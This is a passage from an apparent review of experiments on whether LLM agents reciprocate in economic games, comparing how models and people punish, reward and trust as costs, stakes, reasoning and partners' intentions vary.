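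GPT-4o's acceptance of a $1 offer doesn't settle the question either. People often reject such offers, so the model wasn't copying them, but textbooks explain that a purely selfish responder should accept any positive amount. Because the game is famous, the model's training data could include both the human answer and the selfish one, and the model could be repeating whichever it gives.

Experimenters can make recitation harder by using unpublished games. Chen and colleagues discuss a developer who adds a layer that recognises famous games and plays them fairly. They recommend drawing the payoffs, wordings and settings from a range too large to prepare for, and point out that fair play can be detected as artificial if it ignores the payoffs. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) recounts the economist John Horton's 2023 argument that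 models have probably read many experiments but can still generalise to new situations.

Studies cited in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that changing the story around a game can dramatically change a model's strategy, even when the payoffs are identical. So to test whether an agent is repeating a result it has seen, the experimenter has to use an unfamiliar story as well as unfamiliar payoffs. If the agent still punishes less when punishing costs more, it isn't repeating a particular result, though it may have absorbed a general rule that people behave this way.

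### Paying a model in tokens

In *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (2022), Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich tried to give a model something at stake by using tokens, the units of text that OpenAI charges its customers for. They tested text-davinci-003, which is now only of historical interest.

Johnson told the model that if it wrote "B", he would buy a stated number of tokens to use its services. If it wrote "A", he would choose how many to buy, from none to three times that number. Writing "A" therefore meant trusting him. The sums ran from $5.30 to $16.20 in steps of 10 cents, giving 110 games per condition, and Johnson paid with his own money. In a comparison condition, the prompt emphasised that the payments were hypothetical. In another pair of conditions, an unspecified random process determined the payoff from "A", so choosing it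 involved uncertainty but no trust.

| Share choosing "A" | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, payment described as real | 94% | 70% |
| Trust game, payment described as hypothetical | 24% | 41% |
| Random process, payment described as real | 0% | 0% |
| Random process, payment described as hypothetical | 9% | 3% |

The model chose to trust more often when the prompt described the payment as real. The random-process conditions make it unlikely that a preference for uncertainty or for the letter A explains this difference. But the gap in trust between real and hypothetical payment shrank from 70 percentage points to 29 in the second experiment, after the researchers made the wording more uniform across conditions and automated the questioning. Small differences in wording may have produced much of the original effect.

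A more basic problem is that, for the model, real and hypothetical payments differed only in wording. Johnson and Obradovich were still buying the promised tokens when they wrote the paper, because OpenAI limited how fast they could buy them. The model's answers would have been the same if they had never bought any. The purchase also brought OpenAI revenue and let Johnson use the model, but it's unclear what the model gained.

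The experiment therefore doesn't answer the objection that points are only words. It doesn't show sensitivity to cost either, since the researchers kept the multiplier at three and varying the stake made no detectable difference. The same two researchers later wrote a paper with a more guarded title, *Testing for completions that simulate altruism in early language models* (2025).

### Payoffs that training acted on

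A better reply is based on how the agents were trained. Losing reward shaped the reciprocating imitators in the Coins game, for example, and would have done so however anyone had described it. More reward is better for such an agent by the only standard used in its training, and its actions determine how much it gets. This fully answers the objection about saliency and provides a partial counterpart to personal loss, but no counterpart to anger or enjoyment.

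For LLM agents, the closest evidence comes from training on examples. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices hardly changed with the payoffs in their games. Telling the model to be purely self-interested modestly changed its average behaviour but didn't make it respond to the payoffs. The researchers then trained versions of the model on a few hundred invented examples, each pairing a set of payoffs with the choice that a chosen formula prescribed and the reasoning for it. The preferences they estimated from the trained models' new choices were clearly closer to the formula.

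So a model that largely ignores payoffs in a prompt can learn to act on them. But the training showed the model correct answers instead of penalizing it for wrong ones, so it learned a rule for responding to costs without ever bearing one. A sceptic could fairly call this better-informed imitation.

### Features inside the model

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of generous choices inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose parameters anyone can download. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. These features often correspond to recognisable ideas.

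The researchers ran the dictator game with two prompts that differed by one word, calling the decision-maker either "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away 49.1 percent under the first prompt and 22.1 percent under the second. The researchers then picked the 2,048 features that best distinguished the two cases. To test whether these features affected giving, they kept the "generous" prompt but replaced some features' activity with the values recorded under the "selfish" one. Replacing the 328 features that were most active in tasks needing step-by-step reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing 328 other candidate features chosen at random reduced it by 0.6 points.

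They then combined the important features into a single adjustment and applied it without mentioning generosity or selfishness in the prompt. In the trust game, the first player's average investment rose from 16.4 percent of its money to 43.2 percent when they pushed the model in the generous direction, and fell to 2.8 percent when they pushed it the other way. The same adjustment hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just making every number larger.

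One adjustment, found in one game, changed the model's behaviour in several, which counts against the idea that a model stores a separate memorised answer for each famous game. It doesn't refute imitation in general, because the researchers found the features by asking the model to play a generous or a selfish character, and the adjustment may make it play that character more strongly in every game.

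Adjusting the model in the generous direction raised the smallest offer it would accept as a responder in the ultimatum game. An unconditional altruist would accept less, since rejecting an offer hurts the proposer. The features therefore seem to involve a standard of fairness that the model will give up points to enforce, which is closer to reciprocity than simple generosity is. But the study didn't compare chosen offers with random ones, so an aversion to inequality would also explain the result.

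There was little sign that emotion influenced the model's gifts. Changing features that promoted words such as "hate" and "sad" had little effect, while changing features that promoted words such as "split", "equal" and "zero" shifted the gifts substantially. But nobody had provoked the model, so the experiment can't show whether something like anger would affect its giving after an insult.

### When a trade-off is enough

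Defenders of revealed preference can reply that a stable trade-off predicts what an agent will do, even if the agent lacks human motives. Chen and colleagues defend this position, but they require any formula for the trade-off to predict choices in situations that the researchers didn't use to estimate it. A good fit isn't enough, because a simple formula can summarise any set of choices.

The same choice can have several causes, and they lead to different predictions. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found in *How does AI Distribute the pie?* that some models made generous offers in the ultimatum game that looked altruistic, but the models' reasoning cited the risk that the other player would reject the offer. If that reasoning reflects what drove the choice, the generosity should disappear in a dictator game, where the recipient can't reject anything. A formula that recorded the offers as altruism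 would wrongly predict that the generosity continues.

This reply therefore answers the objections about feelings and the lasting self, but only for a model whose trade-off has passed such a test. It can't show that the agent sacrificed anything, so a sceptic who uses "reciprocity" only for behaviour that involves sacrifice can accept every prediction and still not call the agent's behaviour reciprocity.

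### Whose cost counts

When an agent handles real resources, somebody does bear the cost, but usually not the agent. Suppose a purchasing agent controls $500 of its user's money, and a supplier's agent delivers 90 parts after promising 100. For $20, the purchasing agent can file a complaint that costs the supplier $60 and brings no refund. The price of punishing is one third of the supplier's loss, and the user pays it.

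Spending the user's money on a complaint is a sacrifice, and so negative reciprocity, only if the agent and its user count as one party. If they are separate, an agent that files the complaint at any price may be strongly inclined to punish, or it may be careless with other people's money. An agent that never files one may be indifferent to the broken promise, or it may be protecting its user. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by keeping the price the same while changing whose account is charged, and by varying whether the user has authorised spending on complaints.

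Losing part of a computing budget affects an agent more directly. Suppose two agents each have 50,000 tokens for a programming task, and one can give up 5,000 of its own to remove 15,000 from the other. If it does, it has less room to reason and may fail the task. The loss changes what the agent can do, however the prompt describes it, so saliency holds in a way it didn't for Johnson and Obradovich's purchases. The agent still enjoys nothing, and a failure also affects the user who wanted the program.

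Even deciding whether to punish costs money. Belotti and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens and list a price of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, so the longest allowed answer costs about 5 cents. If each point in a game is worth a cent, an agent can spend more of someone's money thinking about a 2-point fee than the fee is worth. People experience thinking as effort, which Smith counted among the subjective costs that a reward has to outweigh. An LLM agent is not charged for its reasoning unless the experimenter includes a charge in the prompt.

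Retaliation can also take up the user's time. An agent that retaliates by delaying its replies for a day pays no fee under the rules of most games, but its user waits a day longer for the parts. The agent loses nothing by waiting, so an experimenter who wants to measure the loss from this retaliation has to ask how much the delay matters to the user.

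## Do AI agents punish and reward less when it costs more?

In the most direct test, three of four language models punished less as punishment became more expensive, though cost affected all three less than it affected people. The fourth, an old model, punished more as the cost rose. Other studies are less useful here because they varied only the stake or measured punishment at a single cost. There is even less evidence on how cost affects rewarding.

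### Punishment at ten fees

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a third-party punishment game. In each of 60 trials, one of two players divided 30 points they had earned together, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer with 10 points then chose whether to pay a fee of 0 to 9 points to cut the divider's earnings to zero. Punishing did not change the other player's share. Every trial had a new pair of players, so the observer could gain nothing later by punishing.

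The observers in the main experiment were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and 4,068 LLM agents. A follow-up added 142 people. The agents were runs of only four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each model was run 1,017 times, each time with a prompt containing the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one of the human participants. One questionnaire measured how strongly a person resents seeing others treated unfairly, so the prompt gave each agent a hint about how to react.

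People punished less as the fee rose. Each 2.9-point increase in the fee (one standard deviation) cut the odds of punishing by 55 percent. At that rate, a person who punishes half the time at a fee of 3 would punish about 30 percent of the time at a fee of 6, and 16 percent at a fee of 9. People responded this way even though a point was worth only 0.01 yuan, which made the highest fee worth little more than a US cent.

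The models punished far more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. The models' punishment jumped once the divider kept 16 points instead of 15, then hardly changed as the split became more unequal. They also generally responded less to the fee than people did.

To compare the influences on each decision, Liu and colleagues trained a separate program to predict it from the split, the fee and the observer's own ratings of how it felt. They then calculated how far cost and emotion pushed the predictions towards punishing (positive scores) or away from it (negative scores):

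| Observer | Effect of higher cost | Effect of stronger emotion |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.29 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | −0.23 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.09 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.14 | 0.08 |

These scores are based on shares of the total influence, so a large share for emotion leaves less for cost. They aren't elasticities. But the researchers also ran regressions that left emotion out, and still found that the models generally responded less to cost.

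The two reasoning models came closest to people. Liu and colleagues compare this to child development, in which children first react rigidly to unfairness and gradually begin to weigh costs. Four models are too few to show that AI models develop this way, and their release order doesn't fit the pattern well, since the DeepSeek-V3 version tested is newer than o3-mini but responded less to cost. The newest of the four dates from May 2025, and developers have since replaced them all.

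The models' weak response to cost may also reflect fees that were too low to show where they would stop punishing, though the fees were high enough to deter many people. The models punished almost every time after any unequal split, and the highest fee came to at most 0.56 points for each point removed. Over this range, an agent that would stop paying at a price of 0.8 would behave the same as one that would pay any price. In the human experiments on the demand for punishment, prices went up to 1.20 and even 4.

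### What each fee bought

Liu and colleagues varied the fee for taking points from the divider, but the number of points a given fee removed depended on the split. The more unfair the split, the less it cost to remove each point. A fee of 5 removed 15 points after a 15:15 split (0.33 per point) and 20 points after a 20:10 split (0.25 per point).

This complicates the finding on unfairness. People punished more as splits became more unequal, and some of that increase may be a response to the lower price. The models' sudden jump is harder to explain this way, because moving from 15:15 to 16:14 lowers the price by only 6 percent. The finding on cost still holds, because for any one split, raising the fee raises the price and changes nothing else.

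Liu and colleagues' published data allow a cleaner comparison. A fee of 6 after a 15:15 split and a fee of 8 after a 20:10 split both come to 0.4 per point removed. If observers punish the 20:10 split more often despite the higher total fee, price can't explain the difference.

The observer also could not punish partially. To punish a divider that had kept 16 points, one more than half, it had to take away all 16. A person might refuse to punish because the fee was too high or because the penalty was far too harsh for the offence. People's milder response to small inequalities could therefore reflect a sense of proportion, and the models' response shows little sign of one. Letting the observer choose how many points to remove would have tested this directly and made it possible to calculate an elasticity.

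### Asking an observer how it feels

Each observer rated how pleasant and how intense its feelings were, once after seeing the split and again after deciding. In the three models other than GPT-3.5, unpleasant feelings were more strongly correlated with punishment than in people. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people. These three models' mood ratings also improved more after punishing than people's did.

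In a second study, the same four models and some new human participants played without being asked about their feelings. Asking about feelings increased punishment. The increase was larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people. Asking also made the models less sensitive to cost.

In the main experiment, every observer had to report its feelings before deciding. That last result suggests this question may partly explain why cost had so little effect on the models' decisions. An agent that handles purchases for a company doesn't normally report its feelings before each decision, so it may respond to cost more than these agents did.

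The second study doesn't rule out the idea that the models had merely absorbed the link between emotion and punishment from their training text, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does. A model trained on many stories in which angry people retaliate could be more likely to retaliate after writing down that it is upset. To check that people weren't simply reacting to an extra task, the researchers had some of them solve sums on the same on-screen grid, and these people punished less than those who rated their feelings. The researchers ran this control only on people, so it doesn't show whether an unrelated question would also have changed the models' choices.

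A further result bears on the two explanations that Anderson and Putterman tested in people, anger and an ordinary taste for punishing. As the fee rose, the part of punishment that the researchers traced to emotion shrank in people but grew in the reasoning models. For o3-mini, it was three times as large at high fees as at low ones. When the fee was low, o3-mini punished unfair splits so often that its stated emotion could make little difference. When the fee was high enough to make it punish less consistently, there was more room for its stated emotion to predict whether it would punish, so the increase doesn't necessarily show anger overriding cost.

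### Larger sums at the same price

Araujo and Uhlig varied the stake in an ultimatum game by asking six models for the lowest share they would accept of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. As in the experiment in Indian villages, rejecting a given share cost the responder the same amount per dollar the proposer lost, whatever the sum.

They also varied whether the proposer was a person or another AI model, and whether the responding model was deciding for itself or advising a person. The table covers a model that decides for itself and faces another AI, which is the case closest to two agents dealing with each other. It gives the lowest acceptable shares according to the lines that Araujo and Uhlig fitted to the answers:

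| Model | Lowest acceptable share of $10 | Lowest acceptable share of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 19% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-5 mini | about 0% | about 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | about 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 50% |

The two Llama models responded to higher stakes in opposite ways. The small one rejected less when more was at stake, as the Indian villagers did. The large one accepted almost any offer when $10 was at stake but required more than half when the stake was $10,000. GPT-5 mini accepted nearly any offer at every stake. Its minimum acceptable offer can't go below zero, so these results can't show whether a larger stake would have made it more accepting.

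Whether the proposer was a human or an AI also affected how much the models demanded, but not in a consistent direction. Averaged over the other conditions, the DeepSeek model demanded 6 percentage points more from a human proposer than from an AI one, while the large Llama demanded 15 points less. Five of the six models ran on a laptop, so the results are weak evidence about the larger models that companies are likely to use as agents.

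*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and also changed only the stakes. Models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, and the researchers prompted each player to minimise its penalties. If its partner cooperates, a player that also cooperates takes a penalty of 2 instead of 0 and reduces its partner's penalty by 8. It therefore takes on 0.25 points of penalty for each point it spares its partner. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which left this ratio unchanged.

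All five models changed how often they cooperated as the size of the penalties changed. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent, GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44 to 68 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 37 to 45 percent. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated least when the penalties were tiny, whereas Rabin's model predicts less cooperation at higher stakes. Qwen3 did become slightly less cooperative as the penalties increased, in line with that prediction.

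Most of the change happened when the penalties were small fractions such as 0.02 and 0.1, so the models may have been reacting to the way the numbers were written. When no penalty in the prompt was larger than 1, all five models also cooperated more if told "You are selfish" than if told "You are cooperative". An experimenter who makes punishment cheaper by writing the fee as a decimal could see a similar change and mistake it for sensitivity to cost.

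The effect of the scale also varied with the language of the prompt. Within each model, it was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and for four of the five models it was largest in English. However, the translations weren't exactly equivalent. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the players to maximise a reward.

Neither stake study measured how much players give up to reciprocate, and Han and colleagues learned little about reciprocity itself. Their players had no separate way to punish or reward. They also generally followed their own previous move more closely than their partner's, so a change in how often they cooperated doesn't necessarily mean they were repaying their partners differently.

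### Reasoning at a single price

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, kept the price of punishing at 0.2 and compared models with and without reasoning. In one game, the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. In another, it had watched one player take points from a second. In both, it could pay 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. These are the numbers of times out of 100 that each model cooperated or punished, first without reasoning and then with it:

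| Models | Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | Punished a partner that gave nothing | Punished a player that took from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95 → 16 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, without and with extended thinking | 100 → 0 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

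With reasoning, models cooperated less in all five families, though the change was small in Claude and DeepSeek. They also punished less when a partner had given nothing. Punishment on behalf of others fell in three families and rose slightly in DeepSeek and Claude, where it was already close to 100.

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned. In a public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 percent when the prompt made it write out 15 reasoning steps first. This is good evidence that reasoning itself reduced its cooperation. Li and Shirado didn't run the same test on punishment.

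Their prompts said that future interaction was uncertain, so a model could have punished in the hope of better treatment later. Punishing was also always Option A, and models sometimes favour the first option regardless of its content. The researchers acknowledge that they should have shuffled the order. GPT-4o scored low for punishing its own partner, so any preference it had for the first option wasn't strong enough to determine every choice.

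Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found that reasoning models cooperated less in the public goods game where agents could choose to join a group with rewards and punishments. Llama 3.3 70B gave an average of 18.7 of the 20 tokens it could contribute each round, about the same as people in the human experiment the researchers based the game on. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4. Their main measure of punishment was the number of punishments for each reward, which was 1.66 for people. It was close to zero for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, 0.5 for GPT-4o mini, and between 0.08 and 0.88 for the reasoning models.

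The higher ratios for reasoning models don't contradict Li and Shirado, because a ratio rises if a model either punishes more or rewards less. Without the amounts, we can't tell which happened.

The same researchers changed the price of punishment in a small side experiment with Llama and o1-mini. Normally, spending 1 token removed 3 from the punished agent, a price of 0.33 per token removed. In one variation 1 token removed 1, and in another 3 tokens removed 3, so the price was 1 in both. Llama still contributed almost everything. The researchers reported contributions but not how much punishment the agents bought, so the results don't show whether the agents punished less when it cost more.

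Even the contributions are hard to interpret. When punishment had a price of 1, o1-mini contributed 6.1 tokens in one variation and 3.3 in the other, but the researchers ran each variation only once, so the gap may be due to chance. They also ran o1-preview, another reasoning model in the study, only once, because a single run cost $55.

### Careful about cost, or less interested in punishing?

Li and Shirado interpret the drop in cooperation and punishment as a move towards individual self-interest. Less punishment at one price could also mean that a model had become more sensitive to cost. Qwen3-30B punished its partner 96 times in 100 without extended thinking and 57 times with it. Here are two invented agents that both punish 57 percent of the time at Li and Shirado's price of 0.2:

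| Price per point removed | Agent A punishes | Agent B punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 52% |

Agent A punishes every offender when punishing is cheap but stops when it gets expensive. Agent B lets many offenders go, and the price has little effect on how often it punishes. A company could limit agent A's retaliation by making it more expensive, for example by charging a fee for each complaint the agent files, but the same fee would hardly affect agent B. The company can't tell which agent it has from a test at a price of 0.2.

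In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs an agent 100 points and gives its partner 200, a price of 0.5 per point given. In their public goods game, contributing costs 50 points and gives the other three players a total of 150, a price of one third. Qwen3-30B with extended thinking never cooperated or contributed in these games, but it often punished at a price of 0.2. An agent that cares about price would be expected to behave this way, but so would one that likes punishing more than giving, and these results can't show which explanation is right.

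Greater selfishness alone can't explain the results for every model family, because it would reduce both giving and punishment. With reasoning, DeepSeek's average gift in the dictator game fell from 49 points out of 100 to 28, but the reasoning model still punished on behalf of others in all 100 trials. Its lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game also rose from 10 points to 22.

DeepSeek is also the only family with the same two models, V3 and R1, in both Li and Shirado's study and Liu and colleagues' test of ten fees. In Liu and colleagues' test, R1 responded to cost about twice as strongly as V3, by the scores in the earlier table. At Li and Shirado's low price, R1 punished on behalf of others at least as often as V3. These results suggest that R1 is more sensitive to cost than V3 but no less willing to punish when the price is low. This resembles agent A more than agent B, although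 the two studies involved different offences and may have used different versions of each model.

These studies can't answer the question for the other four families. Liu and colleagues included o3-mini and GPT-3.5, which respond very differently to cost. But the two models were released more than a year apart and differ in much besides reasoning, so we can't attribute the difference to reasoning alone.

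### The price of rewarding

None of these five studies varied the price of rewarding a partner that had been kind. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, rewarding always cost 1 token for each token the partner gained, three times the usual price of punishing, yet the models rewarded more often than they punished.

This apparent indifference to price could have arisen because a model expected others to return its rewards and so saw them as free. If seven agents each give 1 token to each of the other six, every agent spends 6 tokens and receives 6, so nobody ends up poorer. Agents don't recover tokens spent on punishment in this way.

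The models' explanations give some support to the idea that cost mattered little. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort these explanations by theme. Among the models that sustained cooperation, maximising payoffs came up in 85 percent of explanations for contributions but only 21 percent of those for rewards and punishments. Moral considerations came up in about 1 percent of explanations for contributions and 35 percent of those for rewards and punishments. These are only stated reasons, though, and the figures don't separate rewards from punishments.

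The closest evidence on rewards may be Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's choices hardly changed with the payoffs in their games, which included a trust game. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the two studies that varied the cost of punishment also used models from May 2025 or earlier. The newer models, such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20, were tested only with different stakes. A company that gives a current model a budget can therefore learn little from these studies about how much the model would spend on returning a favour, or at what cost it would stop.

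## Do AI agents respond to kindness or only to unequal outcomes?

The evidence doesn't settle whether AI agents respond to kindness or only to unequal outcomes, mainly because researchers have rarely run the experiment that would separate the two. An agent that only dislikes unequal outcomes should punish an unequal split at the same rate however it came about. One that responds to kindness should punish it more often when the partner chose it than when the partner had no other option or the split was random. Most experiments on people found signs that they respond to both.

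No published experiment on LLM agents appears to have used the random draw, but one early study varied what the partner could have done instead.

### The same choice after different acts

Leng and Yuan had GPT-4 play games that Charness and Rabin designed for people. Player B chooses between two outcomes. In some games, player A has no move. In others, A could have ended the game with a fixed outcome but let B decide. Several games give B the same two options, so an agent that cares only about outcomes should make the same choice in each.

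In one set of games, B gets 400 points either way and chooses whether A gets 400 or 750. If A first turned down 750 points for itself and none for B, letting B choose was kind. If A turned down 550 points each, letting B choose was unkind, because it left B with 150 fewer points. GPT-4 gave A the 750 points in 87 percent of runs when A had no move, 47 percent after the kind act and 33 percent after the unkind one. People gave A the 750 points 94 percent of the time after the kind act and 67 percent after the unkind one, according to the human results reprinted in *General Social Agents* (2025).

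The table shows how often B chose the outcome that was better for A in four such sets:

| B's options (A's points, B's points) | GPT-4, A had no move | GPT-4, after a kind act | People, after the same kind act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750, 400 instead of 400, 400 | 87% | 47% | 94% |
| 750, 375 instead of 400, 400 | 7% | 0% | 39% |
| 700, 500 instead of 300, 600 | 20% | 0% | 25% |
| 600, 600 instead of 200, 700 | 80% | 0% | 78% |

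GPT-4 was less generous after a kind act in all four sets. In a fifth set, where B could keep 800 points or share them equally, sharing fell from 87 to 20 percent after such an act. Neither theory predicts this, because an inequality-averse agent would not have changed its choice and an agent that rewards kindness would have become more generous. Leng and Yuan suspect that the model was poor at reasoning about intentions. The model may also have reacted to the extra text describing A's move, whatever the move was.

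The comparison between kind and unkind acts supports the second explanation. The reported percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each game probably had 15 runs. If so, the gap between 47 and 33 percent is only two answers. The paper is also inconsistent about the 47 percent figure, which its text gives as about 20 percent.

In Leng and Yuan's results, GPT-4 retaliated more by withholding benefits than by giving up its own points to do harm, though they concluded that it retaliates strongly. In four games, player A had turned down 750 points for each player. Player B could then accept 200 points and let A have 800, or reduce A to nothing and keep between 0 and 150. Punishing A therefore meant giving up between 0.06 and 0.25 points for each point taken away, and GPT-4 never did so.

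GPT-4 punished more often when the researchers told it that A belonged to a different group. It still never punished at a price of 0.25, but at the three lower prices it punished in 47 to 67 percent of runs. A had behaved no worse than before, and neither kindness nor the payoffs can explain the difference.

In most later studies of newer models, the agent sees only acts that its partner chose. For example, *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses an ultimatum game prompt that tells the responder the proposer "has decided to offer" a given number of tokens. In Li and Shirado's punishment game, the partner chose to give nothing after the model had given 50 points, which the experimenters doubled, leaving the partner with 200 points and the model with 50. A model that paid to punish could have been responding to the refusal or to the 150-point gap. The same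 doubt applies to the models that punished almost every unequal split in the test of ten fees, because the divider always chose the split.

### Whom the agents punish

A public goods game normally has the same weakness. Suppose four players start with 20 tokens each and contribute 14, 11, 10 and 8, and each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to each player. The player who gave 14 ends with 23.2 tokens and the player who gave 8 ends with 29.2. The least generous player is also the richest, so an agent that punishes that player could be responding to unkindness or to inequality. Neither motive would lead an agent to punish the player who gave 14.

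Some models nevertheless punished generous players in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a June 2026 working draft by Po Han Teo. Teo tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. After seeing what the others contributed, an agent could spend 1 token to remove 3 from any of them.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Change in punishment received per extra token contributed | Correlation between punishment received and punishment given in the next round | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment |
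|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.07 | 0.02 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | +0.62 | 0.02 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 | +0.54 | −0.13 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 | +0.41 | 0.12 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Three of the six models punished players more the more they contributed. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors, which fits both a response to unkindness and a response to unequal outcomes. Teo argues that the models punished generous players by reflex, since the pattern appeared in round one, before anyone had been punished. The 1.5 and 14 billion parameter models did show the pattern in round one, but the 7 billion model punished low contributors in that round and turned against high contributors later. Teo also found that the pattern changed with the wording and says it needs replication.

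One explanation for why people punish generous players is that free-riders are taking revenge on cooperators who punished them. Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, and concluded that the agents don't retaliate. However, the punishment prompt in the paper's appendix lists only the current round's contributions, not any punishment the agent has received. If agents saw nothing else, they had no record of any punishment to retaliate for.

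The finding on cooperation has a similar problem. In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. When the models could punish, their contributions fell by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens. Where the agents punished generosity, giving more was a poor way to avoid punishment. But none of the contribution prompts in the appendix contains a warning that punishment will follow, so the agents may not have known they could be punished.

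Teo also changed the name of the sanction while keeping its cost and effect the same. These are the average final contributions:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Harsher words did not consistently reduce contributions, and Teo attributes the fall in cooperation to the sanction's economic cost. However, the sanction's name still affected contributions. In the 14-billion-parameter model, contributions were 4.4 tokens lower when the sanction was called "points" than when it was called "deduction", twice the drop from adding punishment. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more with a "fee" than with no sanction.

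### What "static level-k" means for reciprocity

Level-k theory describes how many steps ahead a player thinks. In a guessing game where the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess, a level-0 player might guess 50 without any strategy. A level-1 player expects everyone else to guess 50, so they guess 33. A level-2 player expects guesses of 33, so they guess 22. Teo claims that a model takes its level from the type of game it recognises, then keeps that level instead of working out a new response as the game goes on.

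In the public goods game without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' stayed level or rose. Telling the 32-billion-parameter model that it had reached the final round changed its contribution at only one of five temperature settings. An agent this rigid couldn't reciprocate much, because it would treat partners the same whether they had been kind or unkind.

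Yet the same model did respond when the prompt told it how much the others would give. For each extra token from the others, it added between 0.47 and 0.70 of its own, similar to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The 1.5-billion-parameter model added only 0.12 to 0.23. The giver loses 0.6 for each token contributed, and the other three gain a total of 1.2, so the larger model gave up more for partners who gave more. But an agent that wanted equal incomes would also match the others' contributions.

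This evidence all comes from one family of fairly small models, which newer ones have since replaced. Larger models from other developers can base their choices heavily on a partner's last move. In the repeated games that Affonso studied, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 0.3 percent of the time after its partner defected. Those games also gave the model a selfish reason to respond to its partner's moves.

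### Repaying trust

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. These versions are long out of date. Both players started with 12 points. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which the game tripled, and the receiver could then return any part of its new total.

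In a single round, the models returned between 23 and 32 percent of their points on average, compared with 17 percent for people. That could be ordinary generosity, so the researchers tested for reciprocity by checking whether receivers in games of up to six rounds returned a larger share when the sender had sent more. When the sender sent another 10 percent of its 12 points, people raised the share they returned by about 3 percentage points. Models that weren't given a persona ranged from lowering their share by 1.5 percentage points to raising it by 1.1.

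A receiver that returns a constant share of its points treats senders worse the more they trust it. If it returns a quarter, a sender who sends 4 points gets back 6 and gains 2, while a sender who sends all 12 gets back 12 and breaks even.

A receiver that only wanted equal scores would return 33 percent of its points after a transfer of 4, 44 percent after 8 and 50 percent after 12. Its share would rise by about 2.5 percentage points for each extra 10 percent sent, which is close to what people did. The models returned a nearly constant share, which doesn't fit well with either rewarding kindness or wanting equal scores.

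These comparisons are rough because the human data came from 82 women in an experiment on testosterone, and each model played against itself, with several games in a single query. The character assigned to the model also made a large difference. When a die could end the game early, telling ChatGPT-4 to be unselfish raised its response from 1.1 percentage points to 2.8, close to the human figure.

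The most useful missing comparison is Cox's control, in which the experimenter hands out the unequal sums, so the receiver has no kindness to reward. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports a related comparison, in which simulated senders sent more when the receiver could repay them. The senders seem to have expected something back, but this doesn't explain why a receiver would repay.

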